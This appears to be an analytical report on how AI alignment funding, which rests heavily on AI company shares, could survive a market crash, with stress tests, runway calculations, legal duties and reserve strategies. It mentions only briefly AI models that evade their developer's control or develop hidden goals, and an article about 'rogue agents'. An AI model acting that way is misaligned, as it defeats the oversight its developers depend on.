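Expected donations affect grants before anyone gives the money. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees had about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away 10% of that a year would come to $37 billion. Coefficient is already encouraging grantees to expand so that they can use such money well. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that Coefficient's 2026 increase for GiveWell's global health charities, from $175 million to $1 billion, also relied on expectations of future giving by Good Ventures and others. If those expectations fell, Coefficient could have reason to cut grants before any Anthropic founder had sold a share. Expectations of FTX's money raised spending in a similar way before November 2022.

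TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that independent checks on AI companies increasingly depend on what those companies are worth. Berger told Smith that Redwood would clearly not exist without philanthropy. But Redwood's money so far has come mainly from a Facebook fortune, so the warning describes the direction of funding better than its history.

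### Todd's 2024 argument

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, argued in 2024 that AI safety groups should plan for a crash in AI shares. Nvidia had lost about 60% of its value in 2022, and he estimated a chance of about 15% that it would again lose more than half its value within a year, based on the price swings that traders expected. Todd thought a crash could happen even if AI kept improving, because investors had paid for very fast growth and might sell after a single year in which AI revenue failed to double.

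He noted that many donors to safety work owned shares in Meta or Anthropic, and that their other investments would probably fall at the same time, so their capital might halve. He expected grants to become harder to win, though less so than in 2023. He also thought that people who had warned about AI would look foolish for a while, which would make new laws harder to pass and hurt morale.

The market has since moved some way towards Todd's scenario. The main US index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). If it fell by another third, it would be at half its value from the start of October. An index usually moves less than a single company's shares, so this would be more serious than the fall in Nvidia that he considered.

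His argument about funding has become stronger because donors now expect so much from AI shares. His argument about reputation is more speculative. The Hugging Face attack gave people a reason to worry about AI that has nothing to do with share prices and would remain after a market crash.

### A stress test

The damage from a market fall depends on how much wealth funders lose and on the pass-through, the share of that loss that shows up as lower spending on safety. The calculation is:

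funding after the shock = the sum, over all funders, of current funding × (1 − pass-through × fall in wealth)

For example, if Coefficient's donors lose 50% of their wealth and the pass-through is 0.6, its $1 billion becomes $1 billion × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5), or $700 million.

Open Philanthropy's experience in 2022 gives some idea of realistic pass-through values. When its assets halved, its expected pass-through was zero or less for AI and other catastrophic risks. It was 0.6 for GiveWell's charities, whose grants came in 30% below plan. The three scenarios below apply the same pass-through to every funder. The falls in wealth are assumptions, not forecasts, and are largest for the OpenAI Foundation because so much of its wealth is in one company.

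| | Correction | Repeat of 2022 | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in wealth, Coefficient's donors | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Fall in wealth, OpenAI Foundation | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Fall in wealth, other funders | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Pass-through | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Coefficient, now $1 billion | $900 million | $700 million | $300 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, now $250 million | $213 million | $160 million | $50 million |
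| Other funders, now $600 million | $540 million | $456 million | $240 million |
| **Total, now $1.85 billion** | **$1.65 billion (−11%)** | **$1.32 billion (−29%)** | **$0.59 billion (−68%)** |

Even the crash would leave about as much money as the same list shows for 2025, roughly $570 million. But that would be of little help to a group that tripled its staff in 2026, so much of the damage would come from how quickly the field has grown.

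Changing one assumption at a time in the middle scenario shows which matters most.

| Assumption | Range tried | Total funding |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's pass-through | 0 to 1 | $1.62 billion to $1.12 billion |
| Fall in wealth, Coefficient's donors | 20% to 70% | $1.50 billion to $1.20 billion |
| Fall in wealth, other funders | 20% to 70% | $1.39 billion to $1.21 billion |
| Fall in wealth, OpenAI Foundation | 20% to 70% | $1.38 billion to $1.30 billion |

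Coefficient's pass-through makes the largest difference, $500 million, so Coefficient's decisions after a crash matter more than the exact size of the crash.

There are good reasons to expect a market fall to have little effect on grants at first. Coefficient says it is limited mainly by staff time, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. A donor with more money than it can give away can lose some of it without cutting grants.

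Coefficient also protected its AI work in 2022 at the expense of global health, but AI was a much smaller part of its budget then. It is on track to give about $2 billion to all causes in 2026, roughly half of it through GiveWell. It has already described this year's GiveWell grant as a one-off surge, so it may already be planning some of the most obvious cuts. Pass-through seems likely to be well below 0.6 in the first year after a crash, and higher in the second or third if donors' wealth does not recover.

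The stress test leaves out AI companies because their spending on alignment is unknown. It also leaves out money that donors have not yet given, and losses there could be as large as the cuts the test counts. For example, if Anthropic's founders gave 1% of their $112 billion pledge to alignment each year, the field would receive $1.12 billion a year. If the share price then halved and they kept to 1%, the field would lose $560 million a year in expected funding, slightly more than the $534 million lost in the middle scenario.

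### Cash, cheaper computing and slower progress

Cash that a grantee already holds does not shrink when the market falls. Coefficient's recent multi-year grants could therefore delay the effects of a crash, although promised payments are less secure than cash already received.

Setting shares aside for charity offers less protection. Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025. They can no longer profit from it personally, but it can still lose value. Anthropic employees can put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account from which the donor later recommends grants. If the fund sells the shares before a crash, the money is safe. But these funds have no annual payout requirement, so charities could still wait years for it.

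A crash could also lower the price of renting chips, if AI companies cut back on computing. If the price halved, a research group that spends 40% of its budget on computing could do the same work after a 20% budget cut. Coefficient has been encouraging its grantees to plan larger computing budgets, so a price drop could help more groups than it would have a few years ago. It would do little for a group that spends mostly on salaries or had signed a long contract at the old price.

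Todd's main consolation was that a crash would probably come when AI was advancing more slowly than expected, so alignment researchers would have less money but more time. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* objects that donations are probably needed most if advanced AI goes badly, which is also when AI shares would probably collapse.

Which of them is right depends on why shares fall. If AI models stop improving, Todd's consolation applies. If an AI system causes a disaster and investors flee, donors become poorer just as the work becomes more urgent. The November 2026 sell-off fits neither case well. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed it to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. Those problems could eventually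 slow AI development by leaving companies with fewer chips than planned. But companies could keep improving their models for some time with the chips they already had, while donors would lose wealth immediately.

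## How alignment work can be built to withstand a funding reversal

Alignment groups can best prepare for a market fall while their donors are still rich. Laws protect some safety tasks inside the largest AI companies even when share prices fall. Groups outside those companies depend instead on cash reserves, long-term grants and donors who do not all lose money at once.

### What frontier AI laws require

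Three laws require developers of the most capable AI models to do some safety work.

| Law | In force | Main safety duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Test models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
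| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU act presumes that a model poses serious risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The American laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ and impose most of their duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

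Some alignment work falls under these duties. California counts a model that evades its developer's control as a possible catastrophic risk, so developers must address it in their frameworks. In Europe, most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that helps them show compliance, though Meta refused. Signatories agree to assess the risk of losing control of a model and to give the staff responsible for such risks appropriate money, people and computing power. That clause comes closest to protecting a safety budget, but it sets no amount.

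None of the three laws requires anyone to find out why models develop hidden goals, or how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. A developer that discovers a dangerous tendency can often comply by restricting access to the model, without learning how to remove the tendency. The laws also don't require anyone to fund universities or non-profits.

TikTok kept publishing its reports and answered authorities faster while it cut moderators. An AI company short of money would probably do the same, keeping its framework and incident reports while cutting the research behind them. Another weakness of the state laws is that a developer whose revenue fell below $500 million in a crash would escape most of its duties when it had the least to spend on safety.

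### Promised budgets and shares of computing

A company can go further than the law and promise a budget for alignment research. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power, but the promise failed because nobody outside the company could check or enforce it. An enforceable promise would define what counts as alignment research, set an amount for each quarter, open the records to an auditor and give someone the right to sue.

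California's SB 53 offers one way to protect alignment work, because it requires a large developer to follow its own published framework. If the framework reserved a minimum share of computing for alignment work, that commitment would bind the company, and the state's attorney general could seek a fine if it fell short. But the company could rewrite the framework as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days, and a fine of $1 million is tiny compared with the cost of the computing. A contract with an outside research group would be harder to change, because the group would have to agree.

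A company can promise alignment research either a share of its computing or a fixed amount. Suppose a company with 1,000 units of computing promises 5%, or 50 units. If it cuts its computing to 600 units, 5% is only 30 units. A fixed promise of 50 units would keep the research going, but it would take more than 8% of the remaining computing, so managers would have a stronger reason to break it.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing among customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. In the model, committing a constant share of computing to safety research before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside, unless the safety work also makes models more capable. Taking computing from customers early cuts a 25% probability of catastrophe to 14%, and a 75% probability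 to 51%.

These numbers depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has been able to measure. Taking computing away from customers is also a worse option in a downturn, because the company would be giving up revenue when it most needed it.

Bankruptcy would weaken most promises further. A general promise to the public usually gives no one a legal claim. A research group with a contract would have one, but a US bankruptcy court can let the company abandon the contract, and the group would then normally become an unsecured creditor. If the company owed the group $10 million worth of computing and unsecured creditors received 20 cents on the dollar, the group would get $2 million, perhaps years later.

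Money already in an independent trust is safer if the company paid it in well before becoming insolvent. Otherwise the trust could face a clawback, as FTX's grantees did. A regulator can sometimes defend a company's promise when no creditor would, as the FTC partly did with Toysmart's promise about its customer list. But California's law applies to whoever trained a model, so, read literally, it might impose none of its duties on a buyer who only runs a model acquired from a bankrupt company.

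### Reserves and runway

For a non-profit, the simplest protection is cash. Its runway is:

runway in months = cash ÷ (monthly spending − assured monthly income)

Consider a research group of 20 people that spends $400,000 a month, including computing. Its main donor gives $240,000 a month, other donors give $80,000, and the group has $1.2 million in the bank. The table shows what happens if the main donor halves its grant, and what happens if the group then cuts its spending by a quarter.

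| | Before | Main grant halved | Spending also cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly spending | $400,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| Assured monthly income | $320,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Monthly shortfall | $80,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| **Runway** | **15 months** | **6 months** | **12 months** |

The group loses 37.5% of its income but 60% of its runway. If it waits three months before cutting spending, it uses up $600,000 and the remaining cash lasts another six months. That gives it nine months in total, instead of the 12 it would have by cutting immediately.

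The runway calculation is reliable only if it counts assured funding alone, which excludes renewals that everyone expects and grants that a funder has merely announced. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation in October 2026, three days after announcing it, because of the recipient's public statements. Groups should therefore also calculate their runway without their largest donor, which in this example would be less than four months.

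The group would need $3 million in the bank to keep a 15-month runway after its main grant halves without cutting spending. The extra $1.8 million could otherwise fund all its work for four and a half months. After FTX failed, ARC could set aside its whole FTX grant and keep operating, which supports holding cash. But donors may give less to a group that looks rich, and managers can use up a reserve waiting for a donor who never returns. A rule agreed in advance, such as cutting spending whenever runway falls below nine months, reduces the second risk.

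### Multi-year grants

A long grant moves some of the risk from the recipient to the donor. Suppose a donor makes only three-year grants and a third of them come up for renewal each year. If it halves every renewal after a crash, the total it pays its grantees will be 17% below the pre-crash level in the first year, 33% below in the second and 50% below in the third. With one-year grants, it would be 50% below in the first year.

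Multi-year grants work only if the donor has set the money aside. After a crash, two thirds of the old budget would already be committed for the following year. A donor that could afford only half the old budget would have to break promises, sell more of its assets or refuse every new applicant. Open Philanthropy honoured its existing commitments in 2022 while it paused most new ones, so new applicants were most at risk. Longer grants would increase that risk.

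Some funders commit for several years. In 2025, Coefficient gave the training organisation BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years. In September 2026, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to AI safety over three to seven years, which is about €17 million a year if spent over three years and €7 million a year if spent over seven.

Coefficient's largest recent long-term commitment is in global health. On 30 November, it promised another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028 to charities that GiveWell recommends (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). The 2026 increase will therefore not be a one-off. Coefficient said it made the new promise partly because it expected philanthropic funding to grow significantly.

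This could leave alignment groups more exposed. If Coefficient honours the new promise through a crash, it will have much less room to do what it did in 2022, when it protected AI grants at the expense of global health.

### Endowments

An endowment is a fund that an organisation invests and tries to keep permanently, spending only a small part each year. A smoothed payout rule stops spending from following every movement of the market. One version, similar to rules that some American universities use, is:

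this year's payout = 70% of last year's payout + 30% of (5% of the endowment's current value)

An endowment of $100 million normally pays out $5 million a year. If its value falls to $50 million and stays there, spending 5% of current value would immediately cut the payout to $2.5 million. Under the smoothed rule, the payout falls to $4.25 million in the first year, $3.73 million in the second and $3.36 million in the third. The 50% fall in the endowment's value therefore cuts first-year spending by 15%, a pass-through of 0.3.

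With smoothing, the fund pays out 8.5% of its remaining assets in the first year, so if the market doesn't recover, the fund keeps shrinking and later payouts have to be smaller.

Endowments also require a lot of money up front. An endowment that pays out 5% a year would need $96 million to cover the 20-person group's annual spending of $4.8 million. The same money would pay for 400 people for one year. Someone who expects the most dangerous AI systems to arrive within a few years should prefer a fund that spends everything over five years, which would cost about $24 million for the same group. An endowment makes more sense for something the field will need for decades, such as a university post.

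### More donors

Having several donors helps when their money comes from different sources. The research non-profit FAR.AI raised over $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) cites resilience to funding changes as one reason for having diverse supporters. It lists five main supporters: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

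The five funders are not fully independent of one another. Moskovitz now gives through both Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and CSET began with a large grant from Open Philanthropy. AI companies helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, and Schmidt Sciences gets its money from a former Google chief executive. FAR.AI is still much safer than a group with one donor, because these funders make separate decisions and one can step in when another loses interest. But a long fall in technology shares could hurt all five.

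FAR.AI also planned to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. A group that doubles its staff needs about twice as much cash to last equally long without new funding, so gaining donors may not make it any safer.

The Astralis Foundation diversifies differently, by pooling money from more than a dozen donors in several countries, none of whom dominates. It refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, though its donors may still own AI shares privately. Coefficient Giving is also trying to depend less on one fortune, and in 2025 it more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures.

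Each extra donor brings another application and another set of reports. Lightcone Commons reduces this work by letting several donors consider the same application, for a fee of 5% on top of each grant. But its donors rely on the same 15 evaluators, so a group that those evaluators dislike could lose several possible donors at once.

### Selling AI shares early

Donors can protect their grants by selling some of their AI shares before a crash. Suppose a donor owns $100 million of shares and has promised $10 million a year for five years. If they sell half and keep the $50 million in cash, they can pay the full amount whatever the market does. They would still have $25 million of shares for later grants if the price halved, though if it doubled they would have $150 million in cash and shares, before paying any grants, instead of $200 million.

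*Most donors get risk wrong* points out that many people with AI shares insist on very well-tested charities while keeping their wealth in a single company. It notes that semiconductor and AI hardware shares lost more than $1 trillion in July.

In February 2026, Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* An earlier idea, Manifund's *Proposal*, would have let employees fund charities without waiting for such a sale. In its example, an employee puts $25,000 of shares into a charitable account, and Anthropic's matching scheme raises this to $100,000. Another donor puts in $100,000 of cash and swaps it for the shares. The employee can then give the cash to a training programme, while the other donor holds the shares for later giving.

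A swap moves the risk to another donor, which helps if that donor has no alignment grants to protect. It can also be costly for the seller. Anthropic's valuation was $60 billion in the example and $380 billion by February 2026. The share price rose proportionally less because the company had issued new shares, but an employee who swapped early would still have given up most of the eventual value.

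### The case for keeping AI shares

Some donors deliberately keep AI shares as a form of mission hedging. This means holding assets that rise in value when the problem a donor cares about gets worse, so that the donor has more money when it is most useful.

Suppose AI risk is equally likely to rise or fall, and a dollar does three times as much good if risk rises. A donor can buy AI shares that will be worth $200 if risk rises and $50 if it falls, or a broad fund that will be worth $130 either way. The shares are worth less on average, at $125. But weighted by how much good each dollar does, the average is (200 × 3 + 50) ÷ 2 = 325 for the shares and (130 × 3 + 130) ÷ 2 = 260 for the broad fund.

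The argument depends on AI shares doing well in the dangerous case, but *Does EA’s funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* suggests that they might collapse then. If the two share values in the example are reversed, the shares score only 175. *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* adds that the donor must also be confident about the cause, because a hedge ties their money to it.

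*Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* used a mathematical model to compare two uses for money moved out of a donor's existing investments. The donor could hedge by buying AI-related assets, or could buy the portfolio with the best return for its risk, including some borrowing. Hedging usually came out worse across the assumptions tested. It did better when the AI assets were very volatile and followed AI progress closely, and when the alternative portfolio had modest returns.

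A stronger reason for most donors to avoid hedging now is that Moskovitz, Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation already hold so much AI wealth that alignment research as a whole has a very large hedge, intended or not. Another donor would do more good by owning other assets. Nobody should hedge with money they have promised for next year's salaries.

### Coefficient's policy on AI equity

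In October 2026 Coefficient announced that it would, by default, give away any equity it receives from investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. The shares will go immediately to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that supplies mosquito nets. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that some important safety work happens in companies, and that Coefficient wants to fund it without a financial interest in companies its AI policy grants might affect.

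The policy protects Coefficient's independence much more than its budget, which still depends mainly on one fortune. Coefficient also gives up any profit that could have paid for more alignment research. According to the bulletin, Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

The Against Malaria Foundation bears the risk that its donated shares will become worthless. It seems to understand this, since it told supporters that the gift would produce no cash for some time and that donations remained as vital as ever. An alignment group that received similar shares should be similarly cautious and leave them out when it calculates how long its money will last.

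### Work that is cheap to keep

Some research can continue on little money. A researcher can study how a small model learns to deceive, or test a way of detecting deception, for a tiny fraction of what a frontier model costs to train. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines offered grants of up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models that anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). One suggested project is to train a model to be better at defending computer systems but not much better at attacking them.

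Results from small models may not hold for larger ones, so this work can't replace tests on the most capable systems. Credits are also less secure than cash, because a company can end the scheme when its own money runs short, and they can't be used to pay salaries.

Shared tools spread the cost of testing over many groups, but a tool that only its owner can run becomes unavailable if the owner shuts it down, as Google decided to do with Perspective API. A group can reduce this risk by publishing the code and test data and making sure people at a second organisation know how to maintain them.

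Written records matter because technical staff tend to leave a failing organisation first. A useful record includes failed experiments, the exact settings of successful ones and the reasons for stopping a project. If each member of a 20-person group spends one day a month on this, it costs about one full-time salary. SAIC's guidelines for checking expert systems were much more expensive, but engineers could still use them after the market for those systems had collapsed. Records preserve methods better than judgement, so a new team would still need time to learn.

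### Deciding in advance what to protect

A protection list ranks an organisation's work by what it would keep first if it lost money. Managers who choose during a crisis tend to keep whatever has a customer or a deadline, as companies did when they closed their long-range teams. Open Philanthropy did its ranking after the 2022 losses and had to pause most new grants on AI risk in the meantime. Making the list earlier would save some of that time.

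The 20-person group might divide its $400,000 a month like this:

| Priority | Work | Monthly cost | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legal duties and security for dangerous data | $40,000 | A lapse could cause immediate harm |
| 2 | Tests that others rely on before releasing a model | $100,000 | A missed test cannot be repeated after release |
| 3 | Shared tools and records | $40,000 | Cheap to keep and slow to rebuild |
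| 4 | Long-range research that nobody else does | $80,000 | No law or customer would pay for it |
| 5 | Training new researchers | $40,000 | A gap of a year would be felt for several years |
| 6 | Larger repeats of earlier experiments | $60,000 | These can wait for cheaper computing |
| 7 | Events and travel | $40,000 | Easy to restart |

When the main grant halves, the group stops the last two items and spends $300,000 a month, which gives it the 12-month runway shown in the earlier table. If it could afford only $200,000 a month, it would keep the first three items and perhaps one long-range researcher.

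Other groups would reasonably choose a different order. Ranking the work honestly is the hardest part, because staff whose work is near the bottom may leave as soon as they see the list, and managers may rank everything as essential to prevent that. The list also needs revising every year or so, as other organisations start or stop doing the same work.

### Whether reserves delay urgent work

Money held in reserve is not funding research. If the next two years are the most important ones for alignment, saving for the third year could be a serious mistake.

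The size of the mistake depends partly on how likely a crash is. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked several people how likely leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One replied that the chance was "not that low" and that Anthropic's model Claude had estimated it at 10%. The 10% figure is a guess, but it allows a rough calculation.

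If alignment work loses 20% of its value for each year of delay, holding the extra $1.8 million for two years costs the group about $650,000 worth of work. With a 10% chance of a crash, the reserve is worthwhile if it would save at least $6.5 million worth of work in a crash, or about 16 months of the group's output. That is plausible if the team would otherwise break up and take two years to rebuild. At a 25% chance, saving six or seven months of output would be enough. Donors also halve grants for many reasons less dramatic than an 80% crash, which strengthens the case for some reserve.

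A shared reserve could be cheaper than separate ones. If ten groups each hold an extra $1.8 million, they tie up $18 million, while a common fund of $5.4 million could rescue any three of them. But the groups' funding is correlated, so more than three would likely need help at the same time. A common fund is better suited to a single donor's sudden failure, such as FTX's, than to a general market fall.

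The objection is strongest against endowments and reserves that would last several years. It is weak against holding enough cash for six to 12 months, particularly because a group that still has money after a crash may be able to hire good researchers laid off elsewhere.

### Whether a crash would lower the risk anyway

One person Chen consulted suggested that a loss of funding might be fine because money would be worth much less after a crash. A comment on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* describes how a crash could happen, with models no longer improving quickly, investors stopping their funding, companies cutting costs, and models then improving even more slowly.

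Another exchange under the same post gives a reason to doubt it. Companies build most of their data centres to serve customers, and the chips would still be there after a crash. With fewer customers, computing would become cheap for at least the three years or so that the chips last. Researchers could use it to explore new designs without pressure to release products, and they might find one that is more capable and more efficient.

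The extra time that Todd expects after a crash is a fair reason for a group to hold a smaller reserve than it would if it expected AI to keep advancing at full speed. But it doesn't justify holding no reserve, because a team that has broken up can't use the time.

### A crash as a chance to restrict AI companies

Remmelt Ellen, a campaigner against AI companies, argued in 2025 that a crash would be the best opportunity to restrict them. Ellen expected that executives would be distracted and short of money, journalists would turn against them, and the public would be angry about the waste. Ellen preferred this to waiting for an AI disaster, which might kill many people and still not lead to effective rules.

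Ellen also thought that AI safety groups were badly placed to use the opportunity. Many had tried to influence companies and governments from the inside, and warnings about powerful AI would sound foolish just after AI had disappointed everyone. Ellen therefore wanted donors to fund a separate movement of artists, privacy advocates, environmentalists, families harmed by deepfakes and others who already opposed AI companies for their own reasons.

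Commenters objected that the post asked people to prepare without giving a plan, although Ellen promised one later. They also argued that failing AI companies might not fail together, that richer ones such as Microsoft could buy them, and that Google could keep going on its other income. People might keep using AI as much as before, they added, in which case the anger would come mostly from investors, who are used to losing money. Ellen replied that the failure of one leading company would shake confidence in the rest.

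Ellen's post described Anthropic as losing more than $5 billion a year, but in the first half of 2026 the company took in more cash than it spent, which weakens one of the post's premises. The claim that a crash makes new rules easier to win is also uncertain. The dot-com bust led to a US law on selling customer data in bankruptcy, but the law took five years and its protections were narrow.

Ellen's plan also has a funding problem, since campaigners would need money just when donors with AI shares had least to give. Jaan Tallinn already lists speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI among his funding priorities, but Chen suspects that his wealth, like Moskovitz's, is heavily exposed to AI. Anyone who wants to campaign after a crash would need to raise the money before it, preferably from people whose wealth does not depend on AI companies.
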